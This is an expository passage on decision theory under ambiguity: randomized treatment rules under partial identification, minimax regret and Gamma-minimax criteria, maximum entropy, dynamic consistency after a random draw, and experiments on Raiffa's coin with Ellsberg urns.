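Suppose that in a large set of medical records, half the patients received treatment A, of whom 60% survived, and the other half received treatment B, of whom 80% survived. B may be better, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains what we can conclude from such records without further assumptions. If everyone had received A, at least 30% would have survived, because 60% of half the patients did. The figure could be as high as 80%, because everyone in the other half might also have survived with A. For B, the range is 40% to 90%. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges,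 a problem that economists call partial identification.

Giving everyone B risks a regret of 40 percentage points, if A would save 80% of patients and B only 40%. Giving everyone A risks 60 points. If a share δ of patients receives B, the regret is at most 40δ points when A is better and 60(1 − δ) points when B is better. These two limits are equal at δ = 0.6, where the worst regret is 24 points.

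Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general formula. If A might be better by as much as M_A, and B by as much as M_B, the share that minimizes the largest regret is

δ = M_B / (M_A + M_B), with a largest regret of M_A M_B / (M_A + M_B).

The share is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever each treatment might be the better one. Splitting lowers the largest regret by up to half compared with the best single treatment, and by exactly half when M_A and M_B are equal.

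The result depends on judging policies by regret. A planner who instead maximizes the worst survival rate, a criterion called maximin, would give everyone B, because B's worst rate is 40% and A's is 30%, and both treatments might be at their worst together. Manski shows that maximin favors randomizing only in some problems with two actions, such as when each treatment works exactly where the other fails.

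Splitting a population is also safer than tossing one coin for everyone. The expected regret is the same, but in a large population the actual regret from a split will be very close to that expectation, while the coin may give everyone the wrong treatment. In a 2009 working paper, Manski argued for such "diversified" treatment and added that when patients arrive in successive groups, results from earlier groups can reduce uncertainty for later ones. Some laws and norms forbid a split because they require equal treatment for people in the same situation.

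Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, prove a simple rule for choosing between an untested treatment and a tested one. The planner gives the tested treatment with a probability equal to its success rate in the trial. If it worked for 7 of 10 patients, each new patient receives it with probability 0.7.

### Noisy trials

Real trials are noisy as well as incomplete. Jörg Stoye solved a basic version of this problem in 2012. In his version, a trial estimates a policy's effect with standard error σ, and the true effect in the trial population may differ from the true effect in the target population by up to k. The planner sees the estimate and then chooses what share of the target population to treat.

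The obvious rule, treating everyone if the estimate is positive and no one otherwise, minimizes the largest expected regret only when k is less than about 1.25σ. Suppose σ = 1, k = 3, and the true effect is −0.66 in the trial population but +2.34 in the target population. The estimate will be negative about 75% of the time, so the planner will usually withhold a policy that would have helped. The expected regret is 2.34 × 0.745, or about 1.74. This is the largest expected regret under the rule, and no other fixed cutoff has a smaller maximum.

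Treating a share of the population lowers this to 1.5. No rule can do better, because if the trial population's effect is zero, the target's effect might be +3 or −3, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that infinitely many rules reach this minimum when k is large enough. Any of these rules whose treated share never falls as the estimate rises must randomize for some estimates. Among those, they recommend the one that randomizes over the narrowest range. With σ = 1 and k = 3, it treats no one if the estimate is below −2.99, everyone if it is above 2.99, and a share that rises linearly in between. It treats half the population at an estimate of 0 and three quarters at 1.5. Having so many solutions is awkward in practice, because two planners with the same data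 and criterion may treat quite different shares.

Whether a split is necessary also depends on how the planner measures regret. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The best rule then treats only a fraction of the population whatever the estimate, even when k = 0. In that case, it treats about 92% when the estimate is one standard error above zero.

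### Computing a minimax rule

Formulas like these are rare, and finding an exact minimax rule is computationally intractable in general. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Hedge algorithm to find a rule whose worst-case loss is within a chosen margin ε of the smallest possible.

1. List the candidate rules and give them equal probabilities.
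2. Find the state in which the current mixture does worst.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−ηL), where L is its expected loss in that state and η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the mixtures from all the rounds.

If there are I rules and no loss exceeds M, then 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds are enough for a margin of ε. For the trial with σ = 1 and k = 3, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues used 501 cutoff rules and a margin of 0.15. The formula gives 9,974 rounds, which took about four minutes on an ordinary computer. The resulting mixture had a largest regret of 1.5002, compared with the minimum of 1.5. Each rule in the mixture is deterministic, but drawing the cutoff at random has the same effect as treating a share that rises with the estimate.

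The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. With a million rules and the same M and ε, about 22,000 rounds are enough. Checking each rule to find the best one would take a million searches for a worst state, so a near-optimal mixture can be easier to find than the best deterministic rule. The method needs a reliable way to carry out step 2, which can be hard. Guggenberger and Huang use a related method, fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly makes its best reply to the other's past choices.

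The common shortcut of computing the least favourable prior and using a Bayes rule for it can fail, for the same reason that the northern route is a Bayes rule at even odds but gives a poor guarantee. In the trial example, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues computed a prior within the margin of the least favourable one. Its Bayes rule was the cutoff at zero, which had a largest regret of 1.74, well outside the margin.

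The best mixture is often far from uniform. The same team applied the method to choosing where to run a policy experiment so that its results would carry over to other places. Choosing a site uniformly at random was usually not close to minimax, and when one site was the most similar to all the places of interest, the method assigned it almost all the probability.

### Is minimax too pessimistic?

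The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that Wald's criterion is too pessimistic, and Montiel Olea and colleagues make the objection precise. Suppose the status quo has a known value and the new policy might be harmful. A planner who maximizes the worst expected payoff should then keep the status quo however good the trial results are, because any chance of adopting the new policy lowers the expected payoff if the policy is harmful.

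The usual reply is to minimize the largest regret instead. Rejecting a policy that would have been a great success then also counts as a loss, so the planner has to take good results into account. In the numerical example, a planner using the minimax-regret rule treats everyone once the estimate passes 2.99.

This reply works in most of the treatment problems that economists have solved. But Manski reports a case, also due to Stoye, in which minimax regret also makes no use of the data. It arises when patients differ on a continuous scale, such as age, and the planner assumes nothing about whether patients of similar ages respond similarly.

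Admissibility, a less demanding standard, gives little guidance when the data leave open which option is better. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every rule is then admissible in their setting, including one that adopts the policy only after bad results. A Bayesian can still choose by setting a prior. But Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, point out that data never correct the part of a prior that concerns what the data cannot reveal, so that part can determine the choice however large the sample. They propose taking the worst case only over what the data cannot settle and averaging over the rest, a compromise between Bayes and minimax.

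Part of Savage's objection still applies to the choice of ambiguity set. Widening the set to be safe can lower the guarantee and also remove the reason to randomize. In the project example, mixing raises the guarantee because only one project's odds can be at their worst at a time. If all five could be at their worst together, the manager should choose project 1 for certain, which guarantees 0.50 million. Likewise, the traveller gains nothing by drawing at random if all four restaurants might be frauds at once.

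## What if the prior is only partly trusted?

Most choosers know something about which objective is right, but not enough to trust a single prior completely. A planner may be confident that one objective is the likelier of two without being able to say whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.75. In 1951 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a criterion for this situation. The chooser considers every prior that fits the available evidence and picks the rule with the best worst-case performance across them. Statisticians call the criterion Gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter Γ that denotes the set of priors. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, also trace it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good and point to James Berger's 1985 textbook for a full discussion. It belongs to robust Bayesian analysis, which looks for decisions that do not depend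 on the exact choice of prior.

With V(a, θ) again for true value and δ(a) for the probability of action a, a Gamma-minimax rule makes the following quantity as large as possible:

min over p in Γ of Σ p(θ) δ(a) V(a, θ), summed over actions and objectives.

Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, places the criterion between Bayes and minimax. If Γ contains only one prior, the best rule is a Bayes rule. If Γ contains every possible prior, the criterion becomes Wald's minimax, because Γ then includes the priors that put all probability on a single objective.

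### Two actions and a range of priors

Suppose a town council must choose between two uses for an empty lot. Action A, a car park, is worth 10 if residents mainly want parking (objective 1) and nothing otherwise. Action B, a garden, is worth 6 if they mainly want green space (objective 2) and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of objective 1, A's expected value is 10p and B's is 6(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.375, the point of indifference.

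A council that chooses A with probability x gets an expected value of

10px + 6(1 − p)(1 − x) = 6(1 − x) + (16x − 6)p.

At x = 0.375 the last term is zero, so the draw is worth 3.75 whatever p is. The table compares this draw with the two fixed choices for several ranges of p.

| Range of p | A guarantees | B guarantees | The draw guarantees | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 | A |
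| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.75 | A |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.75 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.75 | The draw |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.75 | B |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | The draw |

Mixing improves the guarantee here only when the range for p includes values both below and above 0.375. If the council knows only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8, A is better than B at every possible value of p. Moving any probability to B then lowers the expected value under every prior in the set, so it also lowers the guarantee. Choosing by a fair coin would guarantee 4, while choosing A guarantees 5. By the same reasoning, with any number of actions and objectives, if one action is best under every prior in Γ, no mixture has a better guarantee.

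Disagreement among the priors is necessary for a gain from randomizing, but not sufficient. If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and the council could also plant a few trees, worth 4 to residents of either kind, it should plant the trees. That option does well enough under every prior in the range that randomizing adds nothing, as with the captain's canal when its delay was only 4 hours.

The draw guarantees no more when p is known to lie between 0.3 and 0.6 than when the council knows nothing about p. Evidence that rules out extreme values of p raises A's guarantee from 0 to 3, but it doesn't improve the guarantee available to a council that can randomize unless it rules out every value on one side of 0.375. But if p is 0.5, the council gets 1.25 less by drawing than by choosing A.

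### Regret reverses the odds

A council that minimizes its largest expected regret also randomizes, but with different probabilities. Suppose it knows nothing about which option residents want and chooses parking with probability x. Its expected regret is 10(1 − x) if they want parking and 6x if they want green space. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.625, where both are 3.75. This is Manski's formula for splitting patients between two treatments, with 10 and 6 as the largest possible losses from the two wrong choices.

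The odds have reversed because one criterion protects against a low benefit and the other against a large regret. A council that wants a guaranteed value gives B the higher probability, because B yields less when it is right and needs more probability to make the two cases equal. A council that wants to limit regret gives A the higher probability, because missing a benefit of 10 is worse than missing one of 6. The guaranteed value and the maximum regret are both 3.75 because each equals 10 × 6 / (10 + 6).

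With a set of priors, the council can measure its regret against someone who knows what residents want or against someone who knows only the correct p. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the three criteria give the following rules.

| What the council optimizes | Probability of A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.375 | Value of 3.75 |
| Regret against knowing the objective | 0.625 | Regret of 3.75 |
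| Regret against knowing p | 0.75 | Regret of 0.9 |

All three lead to a draw when the range extends to both sides of 0.375, and to a fixed choice when it does not. In this problem, the set of priors determines whether to randomize, but the odds used in the draw depend on what the council counts as a loss.

### Choosing the set of priors

The simplest set is an interval. The council might have two surveys, one suggesting a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6, and allow every value in between. Including the values in between doesn't change a rule's worst case, because its expected value is linear in p and so is lowest at one end of the interval.

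Another approach starts with a central prior and supposes that it may be partly wrong. The set then contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × central prior + ε × any other prior,

where ε measures distrust. Statisticians call this a contamination class. If the council's central estimate is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, p can be as low as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and as high as 0.6, so the council should choose A. Once ε exceeds 0.25, p can fall below 0.375 and the draw becomes better.

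In *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, Qiu and Luedtke (2020) define the set of priors by moment conditions, which are limits on averages taken under the prior. An ecologist predicting how many new species a second survey will find may be unable to state a prior over all possible mixtures of species, but may be willing to say that the expected number of species is between 200 and 300. A limit on a probability is a special case, because a probability is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

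All these methods produce an interval for p when there are only two objectives, but they can produce quite different sets when there are more. A contamination class lets the suspect share of probability fall on any objective, including a single bizarre one, while a moment condition can allow large shifts of probability as long as the average stays the same.

### The least favourable prior

For p between 0.3 and 0.6, the council's best response is worth the larger of 10p and 6(1 − p). This value is smallest at p = 0.375, where both actions are worth the same, so that is the least favourable prior. A does worst at p = 0.3 and B at p = 0.6, but the council can avoid either loss by choosing the other action. At p = 0.3, for example, it would choose B and get 4.2.

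Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends to this setting if, for example, there are finitely many actions and objectives, and Γ is closed and contains every average of its members. The best guarantee is then 3.75, the most the council can get under the least favourable prior. The Gamma-minimax rule and this prior form a saddle point, meaning that changing only the rule can't raise the expected payoff, and changing only the prior to another in Γ can't lower it.

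The least favourable prior does not always identify the Gamma-minimax rule, as the ship's captain found at even odds. Choosing A for certain is also a best response at p = 0.375, but it guarantees only 3. If p instead lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the least favourable prior is 0.5, the point nearest to indifference. A is the only best response there, so it must be the Gamma-minimax rule.

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic use this shortcut to remove noise from signals. They break a signal into components, most of which are close to zero, and estimate each component θ from a noisy measurement d. Their priors put a fixed probability ε on θ = 0 and spread the rest in any symmetric way between −m and m. If m is not too large, the least favourable prior splits the rest equally between the two extremes. With noise of standard deviation 1, the Gamma-minimax estimate is

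m sinh(md) / [cosh(md) + (ε / (1 − ε)) exp(m²/2)],

where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. For ε = 0.5 and m = 2, the formula shrinks a measurement of 1 to 0.65 and a measurement of 3 to 1.93. The rule is deterministic because estimates, like the doctor's doses, can be averaged, and the loss is the squared error.

A chooser can use the least favourable prior to find a rule with a good guarantee without believing the prior. It restricts every signal component to exactly −2, 0 or 2, which is unrealistic for real signals.

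### The link to maximum entropy

Another approach is to pick one distribution to represent the whole set. The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes championed, picks the one with the highest Shannon entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), a standard measure of uncertainty. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, show that this principle and the worst-case approach are dual formulations of the same problem.

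Grünwald and Dawid start with a forecaster who announces a probability q(x) for each outcome and receives a penalty of −log q(x) for the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who knows the true distribution does best by announcing it, and the expected penalty is then the distribution's Shannon entropy. Even a well-informed forecaster therefore does worst under the highest-entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid extend the idea to other decisions by defining the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss available to someone who knows it. Under broad conditions, the distribution that maximizes this generalized entropy over Γ is the least favourable one, and some best response to it is Gamma-minimax.

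One worked example uses a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1 and has a known mean, such as tomorrow's change in a price, with a mean of 0.25. The least favourable distribution depends on the forecaster's task.

| Task | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Gamma-minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce probabilities, with the logarithmic penalty | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.466 | Announce these probabilities |
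| Guess the exact change | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 | Guess 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3 |

Only the forecaster who guesses the outcome randomizes. Always guessing 1 might be right only 25% of the time, and always guessing 0 might never be right. Guessing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3 is right with probability (1/3)p(0) + (2/3)p(1). Since p(1) − p(−1) = 0.25 and the three probabilities sum to 1, this equals 1.25/3, or about 42%, under every distribution with a mean of 0.25. Once the mean exceeds 0.5, the forecaster should always guess 1.

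A forecaster who announces probabilities gains nothing by randomizing, because the announcement can already express uncertainty. Choosing at random between two announcements would incur a larger penalty, on average, than announcing their average.

The council's problem shows why the entropy must match the decision. Shannon entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where A is the best choice, but A guarantees only 3 when p may be as low as 0.3. The generalized entropy for the council's payoffs is highest at p = 0.375. Every mixture is a best response at that point, so the council must still select the right one. Grünwald and Dawid note the same difficulty for guessing games, and they take no position on whether to adopt maximum entropy or Gamma-minimax as a principle.

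### Treatment choice with half a prior

Data often support a prior on some quantities but provide no information about others. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, apply Gamma-minimax to this situation, using expected regret as the loss. One of their cases is Stoye's noisy trial, where the effects in the trial and target populations may differ by up to k. They assume that the effect in the trial population is either μ or −μ with equal probability, and allow any prior for the effect in the target population that keeps it within k of the trial effect.

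Take μ = 1 and k = 3, and let the trial's standard error be 1. If the trial population's effect is 1, the target's may be anything from −2 to 4. A planner who knew the trial population's effect would minimize the largest regret by treating (k + μ)/(2k), or two thirds, of the target population. If the effect were −1, the share would be one third.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that whether the planner should randomize depends on how that two thirds compares with the chance that the trial estimate has the right sign. Here the chance is 84%, which exceeds two thirds, so infinitely many rules are optimal. They all treat two thirds of the population on average when the trial population's effect is 1 and one third when it is −1. One of them treats 74% after a positive estimate and 26% after a negative one. The worst expected regrets are as follows.

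| Rule | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone if the estimate is positive, otherwise no one | 1.68 |
| Treat everyone if the estimate exceeds 0.57, otherwise no one | 1.61 |
| Treat 74% if the estimate is positive, otherwise 26% | 1.33 |

The second row shows the best result a single cutoff can achieve, and a cutoff of −0.57 does equally well. The half-prior also helps, since the smallest possible worst-case regret without it was 1.5.

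A less accurate trial can remove the reason to randomize. If the standard error is 3, the estimate has the right sign only 63% of the time, which is less than two thirds. The unique optimal rule is then to treat everyone after a positive estimate and no one after a negative one. The noise in the trial already makes the decision vary enough, so randomizing further would only waste information. Similarly, when the planner has several separate estimates, some deterministic rules are optimal even if the data are accurate, because they use an uninformative part of the data as their source of randomness.

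Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that randomizing can still be best when the planner waits for the data and then takes the worst case over the updated priors, although a Bayesian with one prior would not need to randomize at that stage. The unique best choice is to treat two thirds after a positive estimate and one third after a negative one, whatever the trial's accuracy. These shares conflict with the 74% and 26% planned in advance. Randomizing becomes unnecessary under both approaches only when k is no larger than μ, because the trial population's effect then determines whether the policy can harm the target population.

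Aradillas Fernández and colleagues chose the two-point prior to make the problem solvable. They conjecture that the results hold qualitatively for richer sets of priors, but have not proved it.

### Is the set arbitrary?

Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic defend the use of a set of priors on the ground that many priors match the same partial knowledge, so nobody can specify a single one exactly. A critic can reply that nobody can specify the limits of the set exactly either. The council should build the car park for certain if it puts the lower limit of p at 0.38, but with a probability of only 0.375 if it puts the limit at 0.37. No survey of residents could justify choosing one of these limits over the other.

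The sudden change in the rule has little effect on the guarantee, which is 3.8 with the first limit and 3.75 with the second. A council that used the wrong limit would lose at most 0.05 of its guarantee. But if p is really 0.6, the choice matters a lot to residents, because the car park is then worth 6 and the draw 3.75.

A better reply is to use sensitivity analysis, which varies the set instead of defending one version of it. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig construct sets of priors around a benchmark prior for this purpose in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*. The council can start at p = 0.5 and raise the contamination ε until its decision changes, which happens at 25%. It then has to judge only whether its distrust of the estimate is well below or well above 25%, which is easier than naming an exact ε. If the answer is unclear, another survey is useful if it can show which side of 0.375 the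 probability lies on, but one that only narrows the range around 0.375 will not improve the guarantee.

This reply makes the dependence on the set visible but does not remove it. The 25% threshold depends on the benchmark of 0.5. With a benchmark of 0.45 it would be about 17%, and with 0.4 only about 6%. The shape of the set also matters when there are more than two objectives, and only enlarging a contamination class will not show what a moment condition would have allowed. None of these sets includes an objective the chooser never thought of, however large ε becomes.

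## Does the protection last once the random draw has been made?

Before drawing one of four slips of paper, the traveller is guaranteed an expected value of 6.5. After the draw, if the restaurant named on the slip is the fraud, dinner will be worth 2. The draw revealed nothing about the restaurants, but the worst case is now as bad as if the traveller had picked one without drawing.

The guarantee applies to the expected result of drawing at random, not to the result of any particular draw. Similarly, the method behind a 95% confidence interval captures the true value 95% of the time, but any particular interval either contains it or doesn't. Someone who makes thousands of unrelated choices at random can expect an average close to the guarantee or better, but the traveller eats only one dinner, which will be worth either 8 or 2.

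### Expected loss and the chance of disaster

A single high-stakes choice can have a low expected loss and still carry a large chance of disaster. Drawing between the northern and southern routes gave the ship's captain an expected delay of 5 hours, compared with 6 hours for the canal. Suppose the cargo spoils if the delay exceeds nine hours. If the storm is in the north, the draw has a 3/8 chance of spoiling the cargo, while the canal has none.

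The captain can correct this by changing the measure of loss. If a spoiled cargo counts as a delay of 100 hours, the minimax rule is to take the canal for certain.

A guarantee in expectation puts some limit on the chance of disaster. By Markov's inequality, if losses are never negative and the expected loss is at most L, the probability of losing D or more is at most L/D. If the expected delay is at most five hours, the probability of a delay of ten hours or more is at most 5/10, which is not very reassuring.

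A chooser who cares only about avoiding disaster can assign a loss of 1 to disaster and 0 to everything else, so that the expected loss is the probability of disaster. In the 100-colour version of the urn game that Delage and colleagues describe, naming a colour at random reduces this probability to 1%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the stakes and on whether a safe option exists.

### Who moves last?

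A museum has two doors and one guard. If the guard always watches the front door, a thief who knows this uses the back. If the guard tosses a coin each night to choose a door, a thief who knows about the coin but not the result gets caught half the time. A thief who can see where the guard is standing uses the other door and never gets caught, so the coin toss gives no protection against him.

Randomizing hedges if nature's choice is already fixed or cannot depend on the result of the draw, but not against an opponent who sees the result and then responds. Delage and colleagues note that planners of security patrols commonly randomize against opponents who can observe only the probabilities.

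Drawing slips protects the traveller from a restaurant that bought its reviews last month, but it would fail if one owner ran all four restaurants, saw the booking and sent the bad cook to the chosen restaurant.

### Raiffa's coin

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which reasonable people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A player bets on white, green or yellow and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn from its urn. Many people bet on white. But if they think green has at most a 49% chance, they should think yellow has at least a 51% chance and bet on yellow.

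The decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 by proposing that the player flip a coin, then bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the share of green balls is g, the chance of winning is ½g + ½(1 − g) = ½. This beats white's 49% whatever g is, so a player with a coin has no reason to bet on white.

One objection is that the player still faces unknown odds after the coin lands. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, builds a model around this point. A person values a draw at

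δ × (worst case of the average) + (1 − δ) × (average of the worst cases),

where δ is a number that describes the person. Suppose the player knows that between 30% and 70% of the balls are green. The coin wins half the time in every case, so the worst case of the average is 0.5. Each colour separately might win only 30% of the time, so the average of the worst cases is 0.3. The coin is then worth 0.3 + 0.2δ. Someone with δ = 1 agrees with Raiffa, and someone with δ = 0 sees no benefit in the coin. Only a person with δ above 0.95 would prefer it to white.

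Saito's model allows people to have different attitudes to randomizing. Saito reports an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler in which 35 people disliked unknown odds. Of these, 17 were indifferent to tossing a coin beforehand, while some of the others wanted the toss and some avoided it.

In Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), the value of the coin depends on the order of moves. The chooser believes that nature has settled part of the matter already and will settle the rest after the chooser moves. For example, someone may already have decided whether the urn will be mostly green (60% to 80%) or mostly yellow (60% to 80%), but will fix the exact share only after the coin lands. If the urn is mostly green, a bet on green wins at least 60% of the time and a bet on yellow at least 20%, so the coin guarantees the average, 40%. The guarantee is the same if the urn is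 mostly yellow. This is better than the 20% that a fixed bet guarantees, but worse than Raiffa's 50%.

Raiffa's argument seems right for an urn that someone has already filled and sealed. It weakens to the extent that something still undecided could depend on the coin flip.

### Wanting to draw again

Even with a sealed urn, a player who judges each bet by its worst case will want to toss the coin again after it lands heads, because a bet on green now guarantees less than white's 49%, while another toss offers 50%. The player will want to toss again after every other result too. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that such a player may end up betting on white.

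Economists call a plan dynamically inconsistent when it is best beforehand but stops looking best partway through. In an example from Delage and colleagues, a manager who minimizes semi-variance minus expected value does best by drawing at random between projects 1 and 4. But project 2 has a lower risk than either, so the manager will want to switch to it whichever project is drawn.

The same happens to the manager who maximizes the worst-case expected value, because project 1 has a better guarantee than any of the three projects in the best mixture has on its own. A manager who always switches to project 1 after the draw is in effect just choosing project 1, which guarantees 0.50 million instead of the mixture's 1.48 million.

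Occasional redraws also weaken the protection. Suppose the captain dislikes the northern route and redraws once whenever it comes up. The probability of taking it falls from 3/8 to 9/64, and the expected delay from a southern storm rises from 5 hours to about 6.9, so the canal would have been better.

The draw gives no information about where the storm is, so the urge to switch comes entirely from recalculating the worst case after the draw, as if the storm's location could be chosen again. A captain who instead reasons from the least favourable prior, which is even odds, has no urge to switch to the canal, because both routes in the draw look better. But the two routes also look equally good, so this captain has no reason to follow the draw rather than take the other route.

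Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, prove a general version of this. If a minimax rule has a least favourable prior, then the action it prescribes after any data is a best choice under that prior, updated on the data. Sticking to the rule therefore makes sense to someone willing to believe the updated prior. Even odds on a storm are easy enough to believe, but in other cases the prior is harder to accept.

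### When the data make a good rule look bad

Lim and Park give an example, originally Stoye's, of a trial that assigns patients to an old or a new treatment by fair coin tosses. Of the 1,000 patients given the old treatment, 550 recover, and of the 100 given the new one, 99 do. The rule that minimizes the largest expected regret chooses the treatment whose recoveries exceed half its group's size by the larger number. That excess is 550 − 500 = 50 for the old treatment and 99 − 50 = 49 for the new one, so the rule chooses the old treatment.

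Under every least favourable prior in this problem, the two recovery rates differ by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, so hardly anyone could believe the updated prior. The example is extreme. Fair coins would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, so being wrong in this case adds almost nothing to a rule's expected loss. However, Lim and Park also find conflicts between this rule and a standard significance test in simulated trials with 1,000 patients, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

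Their other example does not depend on such an unlikely outcome. A planner has two studies of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second's. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second shows an effect of zero or more. If the results are 5 and −0.05, the planner rejects the policy, even though the first study alone suggests an effect of at least 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04 in the target population.

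Lim and Park propose criteria that avoid such conflicts. Write z for the data and μ(z) for the probability that the chooser gives to seeing them. For each z, the chooser also decides in advance which set of beliefs Q(z) to use, such as all those compatible with a confidence interval. The best rule maximizes

Σ μ(z) × (the worst expected value over Q(z) of the action taken after z).

Each term depends only on the action taken after one possible set of data, so the chooser can maximize the terms separately. The action that was best when planning is therefore always still best once the data are in. But the chooser needs probabilities for the data and gives up the original guarantee, which was based on the worst case for the whole plan.

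These criteria still allow a random action, because the chooser evaluates the draw before seeing its result. If the result also counted as data, randomizing could never help, because the value of a draw would be an average of the guarantees of fixed actions, which cannot exceed the largest of them. This is Saito's case of δ = 0. A chooser who judges by the worst case again after every event, including the draw, therefore cannot use randomization as a hedge.

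### Updating a set of priors

The same conflict affects Gamma-minimax, the criterion that takes the worst case over a set of priors. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) asks under what conditions a decision-maker may wait for the data, update every prior in the set, and only then take the worst case.

In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of its effect in the study population. The planner also believes the target effect is zero on average. Suppose a test identifies the study population's effect correctly 90% of the time. Before the test, a plan to adopt the policy whatever the result has an expected effect of zero under every prior the planner considers.

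Taking the worst case after each result gives a different answer. After a bad result, the worst prior puts the possible target effects at −3 and 3, for an expected effect of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −2.4. After a good result, the worst prior puts them at −1 and 1, for an expected effect of 0.8. These average −0.8. No single prior in the set gives this figure, because it uses one prior after a bad result and another after a good result.

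Lim assumes that all the priors give the same probabilities for the data, and proves exactly when updating leaves the original set of priors intact. The priors must agree on the probabilities of whatever the data can reveal. They may differ on how likely each possibility is within a group that the data cannot tell apart, but these probabilities in one group must not restrict those in another. The belief that the effect is zero on average breaks this condition because it makes the probabilities in one group depend on those in the other. Lim recommends waiting for the data only when the condition holds.

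Even then, the two approaches can prescribe different actions. For example, the planner who intended to treat 74% or 26% of the population preferred to treat two thirds or one third after seeing the data. In Lim's example, without the zero-average belief, the two approaches prescribe the same action if the test is never wrong.

### What commitment requires

A chooser who wants the full benefit of a random draw has to carry out its result. Delage and colleagues suggest having a third party carry it out, signing a contract that penalizes deviation, or announcing the strategy so that the chooser's reputation depends on following it. The chooser must also assign an action to every possible result before the draw and rule out redraws.

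Against an opponent, the announcement should give only the probabilities, since the result must stay secret until the opponent can no longer respond. A sensible commitment would also allow a change of plan when new information arrives. If the captain draws the northern route and then hears a report of a storm there, turning back is consistent with the commitment.

### Do people choose to randomize?

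Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument with their two urns. Some players could choose a bet on a coin, which a third party tossed after the draw from the urns. Others could bet only on the three colours. Before choosing, some watched a video explaining that the coin bet wins half the time whatever the urn holds. Some also watched a second video, which pointed out that the odds are unknown after either heads or tails.

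| Videos watched | Bet on white, no coin on offer | Bet on white, coin on offer | Bet on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| The first | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Players without the coin option heard that they could toss an imaginary coin, yet most of those who watched both videos bet on white. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that some people want a randomizing device because they cannot make a random choice and commit to it on their own. The groups had only 44 to 60 players each, but the gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be explained by chance.

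In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) had people bet on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. Each bag held two chips, one red and one blue in the known bag and of unknown colours in the other. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. When people made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. Others chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, knowing that a die would determine which choice counted. Choosing the unknown bag both times gave them a 50% chance of winning, whatever it contained. In these groups, only 25% to 29% took the known bag for both colours, which suggests that about half of those who disliked unknown odds used the die as a hedge.

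Rolling the die before or after drawing the chips made no significant difference. In a follow-up with 215 people, filling the unknown bag after people had made a single choice did not noticeably change their behaviour either. If people had been randomizing in their heads, filling the bag afterwards should have removed their hedge and led more of them to choose the known bag. The pandemic cut the follow-up short, so it could have missed a modest effect.

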